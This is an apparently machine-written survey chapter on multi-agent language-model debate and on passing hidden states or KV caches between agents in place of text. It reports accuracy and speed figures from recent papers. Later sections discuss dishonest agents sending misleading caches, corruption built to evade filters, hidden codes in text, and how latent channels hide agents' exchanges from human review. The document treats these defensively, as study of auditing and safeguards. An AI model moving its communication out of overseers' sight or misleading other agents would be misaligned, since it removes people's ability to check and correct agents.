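### Setting up a discussion

Each agent should write its first answer before it sees any other, and a program should save the vote on those answers. This preserves the independent evidence with almost no overhead and lets the designer compare the debate's result with the original vote. Weighting the votes by confidence may help a little. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a comparison in which weighted voting worked slightly better than an ordinary vote after the researchers had calibrated the agents' confidence.

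Using different models makes it less likely that all the agents share a mistake. For the pairs of models that Chen and colleagues studied, always picking the right answer when either model gave it would have removed 18 to 77 percent of the better model's errors. No actual discussion can choose perfectly, and mixing strong and weak models often lowered accuracy in Wynn and colleagues' experiments. It therefore makes sense to use models of similar ability that make different mistakes. Giving copies of one model different professions is less dependable. In Choi and colleagues' tests, two rounds of open debate among such copies scored 84.2 percent on medical questions, compared with 82.4 percent for a vote, but only 80.3 percent on school mathematics, compared with 93.7 percent for a vote.

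A designer can also add variety by drawing extra answers from one model. Zhu and colleagues drew ten and started the debate with the five that differed most. For Qwen, this raised the share of questions with at least one correct starting answer from 79 to 91 percent. But if eight of the ten answers are the same and the other two differ, the five selected include both rare answers and only three copies of the common one, whose share falls from 80 to 60 percent. For both models, the method did worse than a plain vote on the full MMLU test. It is best to save the original vote count before selecting.

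Agents can exchange reasons without seeing how many others support each answer. The evidence for withholding this count is indirect, since it shows only that agents alone in holding a correct answer are the most likely to abandon it, and that reasoning still helps when it contains no stated answer. A direct test would run the same discussion with and without the count. The count should still decide the final vote, because agreement among independent agents is evidence that an answer is correct. When Choi and colleagues had agents keep any answer that matched the previous majority, Qwen's average after two rounds rose from 73.3 to 76.3 percent, close to the 76.9 percent from voting alone. The rule helped mainly by preserving the accuracy of the first vote.

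Checks work best when they use something outside the conversation, such as a calculation, a program's test results or the original document. Chen and colleagues' collaborative debate includes a program that checks whether each quotation matches its source exactly. This stops agents from inventing quotations, though not from misreading real ones. Collaborative debate was the only debate method they compared that beat the better single agent on average. But it also changed the agents' goals and had them audit themselves, so it is unclear how much the quotation check contributed.

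Finally, the discussion needs a stopping point. Zhao and colleagues applied the same final judging step after different numbers of rounds. Average accuracy was 76.5 percent with no discussion, 78.3 percent after two rounds and 78.5 percent after three. In one of their groups, at least one agent had the right answer to 84.0 percent of questions at the start, but to only 76.3 percent after five rounds. By then the agents' vote was also right on 76.3 percent of questions, so no correct minority was left to persuade the others.

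A reasonable default is to accept the agents' first answers when they are unanimous and a wrong answer would do little harm, have the agents discuss questions they disagree on for at most two rounds, and save every intermediate answer. On questions with known answers, the designer can then count how many votes changed from wrong to right during discussion and how many changed from right to wrong. If as many votes became wrong as became right, the agents should vote without discussion.

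## Choosing between text and internal states as the channel

Discussion in text is slow partly because a language model has to write each message one token at a time, and the receiver then has to process it. Two models can skip much of this work by using a latent channel, where one sends the other its internal states, the numbers it computes on the way to its next token. Agents trained by reinforcement learning also exchange lists of numbers, but they have to learn that channel from scratch, whereas a language model computes its internal states anyway.

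### What a model computes before it writes

A language model looks up an embedding, a list of numbers, for each token in its input. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's list with information from the tokens before it, and the updated list is the token's hidden state at that layer. The model uses the last token's final hidden state to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one, adds it to the end of the input and repeats the process.

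Layers combine tokens much as TarMAC combines messages. Each token has a value and a key, and the key works like TarMAC's signature. The current token's query determines how much weight each value gets. Earlier tokens' keys and values stay the same as the text grows, so the model stores them in a key–value cache instead of recomputing them. Another copy of the same model can load this cache and continue as if it had processed the text itself.

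Internal states take up far more space than words. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most log₂ 131,072 = 17 bits, while a hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each occupies 65,536 bits. A cache is larger still, because it holds keys and values from every layer. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack* (Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) reports a cache size of 144 KiB per token, or about 1.2 million bits, for the model Qwen3-8B.

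These figures are capacities, and the receiver may use very little of them. A text of 100 tokens carries at most 1,700 bits. Its cache takes up nearly 15 megabytes but carries no more information, since anyone with the text and the same model can recompute it. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) calculate that reasoning in hidden states can be 377 times as efficient as reasoning in text for Qwen3-8B. This figure is also a capacity, because they assume that a hidden state combines 4,096 independent features, each equal to −1, 0 or 1, and count the possible combinations.

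### Five kinds of latent message

The survey *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) sorts the methods by what the sender transmits. CIPHER sends averaged word embeddings. If the sender gives "north" a probability of 0.6 and "south" 0.4, a text message would contain only one of the words, but CIPHER sends 0.6 times the embedding of "north" plus 0.4 times that of "south", so the receiver gets some information about the sender's uncertainty. The two models need compatible embedding tables but no further training.

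A 2025 method by Ramesh and Li takes the hidden state of the sender's last token and inserts it at the corresponding position inside the receiver. This usually needs no training, but it requires access to the internals of both models, and the models must be similar. Interlat sends a whole sequence of hidden states from the last layer. A model doesn't normally take such states as input, so Interlat trains an adapter for the receiver.

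LatentMAS, the system that Zou and colleagues built, shares caches between copies of one model and needs no training. In its chain arrangement, four agents act as planner, critic, refiner and solver:

1. The planner reads the question and its instructions.
2. Instead of writing a plan, it feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input, and repeats this for some tens of steps. A fixed matrix first converts each state into the form that the model expects of an embedding.
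3. The critic loads the planner's cache in front of its own and reasons in the same way, and the refiner does the same with the critic's cache.
4. The solver loads the refiner's cache and writes the answer in text.

Cache-to-Cache connects different models through a trained projector, which converts the sender's cache into the receiver's format and merges it with the receiver's own. The designer therefore needs access to both models and a projector trained for that pair.

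### What the developers report

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) states that the papers introducing CIPHER, Interlat and LatentMAS all reported better results than text-based communication or a single agent, often achieved more efficiently. Liu warns against ranking the methods by such figures, because the papers use different models, hardware and baselines and measure delay differently.

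LatentMAS has the most detailed results. On nine tests, Zou and colleagues report that it was more accurate than agents playing the same roles in text, by an average of 2.8 percent when the agents worked in a chain and 4.6 percent when specialists reported to a summarizer. It was also about four times as fast in both arrangements. The accuracy gains look smaller in the individual results. For the Qwen3 models, they average 1.5 percentage points for the chain and 0.8 for the specialists, so the gain in speed is much more convincing.

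The benefit of using several agents depends heavily on how well a single agent performs. On medical exam questions, Zou and colleagues report 53.0 percent accuracy for Qwen3-8B alone, 75.0 percent for the text chain and 75.3 percent for LatentMAS. LatentMAS took about half as long as the text chain but twice as long as the single model. However, *Beyond Final Accuracy* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 78.9 percent for Qwen3-8B alone on questions from the same kind of exam. The two studies may have used different questions, prompts and length limits, but a well-configured single agent might make any channel unnecessary.

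### Whether the receiver uses the content

Accuracy can rise even if the receiver doesn't use what the sender worked out. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this in LatentMAS by replacing the cache with one from a different question. In one task, the sender saw four made-up facts linking names to code words, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. In the others, the receiver saw the whole question and could answer it alone. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-8B.

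| Cache the receiver loaded | Facts only the sender saw | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| From the same question | 100% | 75.2% |
| From a different question | 11% | 74.8% |
| Filled with zeros | 2% | 60.5% |

The first column of results shows that the channel can carry facts. When the receiver got the cache from a different question, it did worse than guessing among four names, because it usually gave the answer that fitted that question's facts. On the medical questions, a cache of zeros lowered its score by 14.7 points, but a cache from a different question lowered it by only 0.4. Someone who compared only the first and last rows would wrongly attribute the whole difference to the sender's reasoning.

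Cheng and colleagues found much the same on school mathematics and science questions. Across seven combinations of Qwen3 model and test, the right cache changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.5 points compared with the wrong one. They treated differences below 2.8 points as negligible, based on the gain Zou and colleagues reported. That margin is wide if the true gain is nearer 1.5 points, but most of the measured differences were well below either figure. The result makes sense because LatentMAS computes the sender's cache deterministically from the sender's input. If both agents run the same model and see the same question, the cache can save the receiver computation but cannot give it evidence it lacks.

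Zhang and Emu also swapped messages and found larger effects on competition mathematics. Adding the channel raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15 points, but 8.3 of those points remained when the message came from a different problem. For Qwen3-8B, 8.1 of 10 points remained. On school mathematics, Qwen3-4B scored 5.2 points higher with the right message than with one from a different problem, but no higher than with a message the receiver generated for itself using the same amount of computation. These tests used 40 to 100 problems each. With 500 problems and five runs, Cheng and colleagues found a difference of only 1.5 points between right and wrong caches for the same model on the same kind of problem.

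A receiver may not get the facts it needs from the sender. In Cheng and colleagues' test with private facts, the released version of Cache-to-Cache scored 23 percent whether it was given the right cache or the wrong one. They do not conclude that the gains its developers reported are false, and a projector trained differently might do better. A designer planning to connect two different models should still run this test first.

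### When text does as well

The receiver also scored 100 percent when Cheng and colleagues put the four facts in its prompt as text. They did this to check that the task was solvable, not to compare channels, but it still illustrates that a short list of facts fits easily in a sentence.

Li and colleagues compared the channels directly by letting one agent revise its answer after receiving another's message. They adapted LatentMAS and StateBridge, which sends hidden states, to this set-up. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B on medical questions.

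| Message | Wrong answers corrected when the sender was right | Right answers kept when the sender was wrong | Estimated overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 98% | 70.3% |
| Full reasoning in text | 80% | 42% | 70.9% |
| Hidden states (StateBridge) | 54% | 72% | 71.1% |
| Cache (LatentMAS) | 70% | 33% | 69.9% |

The channels' overall scores are almost the same, although the agents behaved very differently. Receivers were more likely to accept advice, good or bad, when it came as text, and more cautious when it came as hidden states. The ranking of the channels also changed from test to test, and text had the highest estimated score on graduate-level science. Telling receivers to verify the message made them more cautious with every channel, so a designer can change this behavior without changing the channel.

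Internal states look better than text when each agent holds a different part of the evidence. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) gave specialists different facts and had a coordinator answer 65 questions. The coordinator got 22 exactly right with the specialists' caches and 15 with text, a difference too small to settle which channel is better. Removing the cache of a specialist with essential evidence changed 10 of 21 correct answers, so the coordinator was using at least some of the caches' content. The caches took up about 279 megabytes per question.

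Jin, Kuang and colleagues (2026) report in *Agent Primitives* that irrelevant material also disrupts agents less when they receive a cache instead of text. When the researchers inserted 25 sentences from other problems into a solution, a second agent finished the problem 77 percent of the time from the cache and 40 percent from the text. This is hard to reconcile with their assumption that a model responds almost the same way whether it loads a cache or reads the text that produced the cache. If the assumption is right, the difference must come from how they arranged or processed the input in each condition.

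### How much of a cache the sender can leave out

Full caches become impractical when agents read long documents. In Rossi and colleagues' main test, three agents read different Wikipedia pages, at least 120,000 tokens in all, and a fourth answered a question about them. At 144 KiB per token, 120,000 tokens produce almost 18 gigabytes of cache. Loading the full cache left Qwen3-8B with too little room to write an answer for any task.

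In the CacheBack method, the receiver sends its question first. The sender measures the attention from the question's tokens to each part of what it has read, and transmits only the parts with the highest scores. With three quarters of the positions removed, Qwen3-8B answered 55.3 percent of questions correctly, compared with 40.7 percent when the agents wrote reports for the same question. With 50 tasks running at once, the median time to an answer fell from 612 to 192 seconds. Even with 94 percent of positions removed, CacheBack was faster and more accurate than text agents of the same size in every model family tested.

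However, most of what CacheBack selects is text from the source pages. Rossi and colleagues point out that the sender can transmit this text as ordinary tokens, making the message about 75 times smaller than the lists of numbers used in their main tests. Only the sender's reasoning steps in hidden states have no equivalent in words. Much of the advantage may therefore come from quoting the relevant passages instead of taking time to write a summary that leaves things out. A text agent that copied the same passages would be a better comparison, and people could read its messages.

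A sender can also leave out layers. In *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) sent the cache of a single selected layer. This made messages 28 to 36 times smaller than full caches and raised accuracy to a level comparable with that of text agents. Cheng and colleagues had less success with KVComm, which also selects layers. With 11 of 36 layers, the receiver identified private facts 32 percent of the time when given the right cache and 23 percent when given the wrong one. With the full cache, it identified them 100 percent of the time. The two methods choose layers differently, but the difference in tasks may matter more. A receiver that can solve a problem alone will do almost as well without the layers that held the sender's facts, so a designer should test any compression on facts that only the sender has.

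### Corrupted and false content

Someone who reads a text message can at least see an error in it. In Brito and Baquero's experiment, specialist agents sent both a cache and a short written statement, and the researchers corrupted some of the caches. Accuracy fell sharply, in some cases almost to zero, but the statements still looked plausible, so a verifier that read only the statements missed the problem. Filters that looked for unusual numbers caught crude corruption but not changes designed to evade the filters.

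Existing safeguards work best against tampering in transit. Brito and Baquero had a program sign a record of each cache before it left the specialist. The check accepted all 774 genuine caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. *KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) instead hides a pattern in the cache that only the holder of a secret key can produce or check. This check correctly classified 1,500 handoffs without a false alarm, and adding the pattern barely changed accuracy on school mathematics.

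Neither method shows whether the content is true. A dishonest agent can sign a misleading cache, and Beheshti and Xu's pattern offers only partial protection against a compromised agent with its own valid key. The designer still has to deal with any incentive the sender has to mislead the receiver. One safeguard would be to store each sender's input and have a trusted copy of the model recompute the cache for a random sample of messages. This would expose a cache that didn't match its stated input, but not a false statement in the input.

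### What a readable record is worth

Liu considers readability the decisive advantage of text, because people can use the messages to find errors and review an agent's conduct. Text also works between models from different companies and keeps working when one of them is upgraded, whereas the new version may be unable to use a cache from the old one.

When text is the only channel, the messages contain everything the receiver got from the sender. An investigator can give the receiver the same text again, change a sentence and see whether the action changes. Hidden codes in ordinary-looking text weaken this advantage but don't remove it. A written statement that accompanies a cache is much weaker evidence, because the receiver may be acting on the cache's contents instead. Defenders of latent channels can reply that readable text may not reflect a model's reasoning. A model may write a tidy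 justification for an answer it reached in some other way, and training can make its text less readable. This is a good reason not to treat messages as a full explanation of why the sender wrote them.

A decoder that turned internal states into words could narrow the gap. Zou and colleagues describe a "debug mode" for this purpose and show that LatentMAS's hidden states occupy nearly the same region as the embeddings of text answers. That overlap suggests related content but doesn't show that a decoded sentence is correct. Cheng and colleagues' made-up facts would allow a stricter test. The decoder should recover all four facts from the cache, and if the tester swaps in another cache, the decoded text should predict the receiver's new answer.

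Hybrid designs use text for what people need to read, such as final answers, and internal states for the steps in between. In Jin and colleagues' system, agents share caches within small groups and between groups, and each group can take the place of a single agent in a larger system. They report that this used roughly a third to a quarter of the time and tokens of text-based systems, and 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as a single agent. The exchanges between groups are no more readable than those inside them, so a designer who wants a record of the intermediate results would have to make each group write its result as text, which would lose some of the reduction in time and tokens. CacheBack's quoted passages are another compromise because people can read most of the message even if a few parts remain numerical.

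### Conditions that favor each channel

Internal states make most sense when all of these conditions hold:

- The agents run the same model under one operator.
- The sender has a large amount of information that the receiver needs and cannot work out.
- Writing messages accounts for much of the delay.
- Nobody needs to read the intermediate steps, and the final output is easy to check.

Before adopting a channel that passes internal states between agents, the designer should compare it with a single agent, with text messages that quote their sources, and with the same channel carrying caches computed for the wrong questions.

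Text is better when the agents belong to different organizations, when their interests may conflict, or when someone would need to reconstruct what each agent knew after a mistake. It also suits short messages, such as a parcel's location, because sending internal states instead would save too little time to justify losing the written record.
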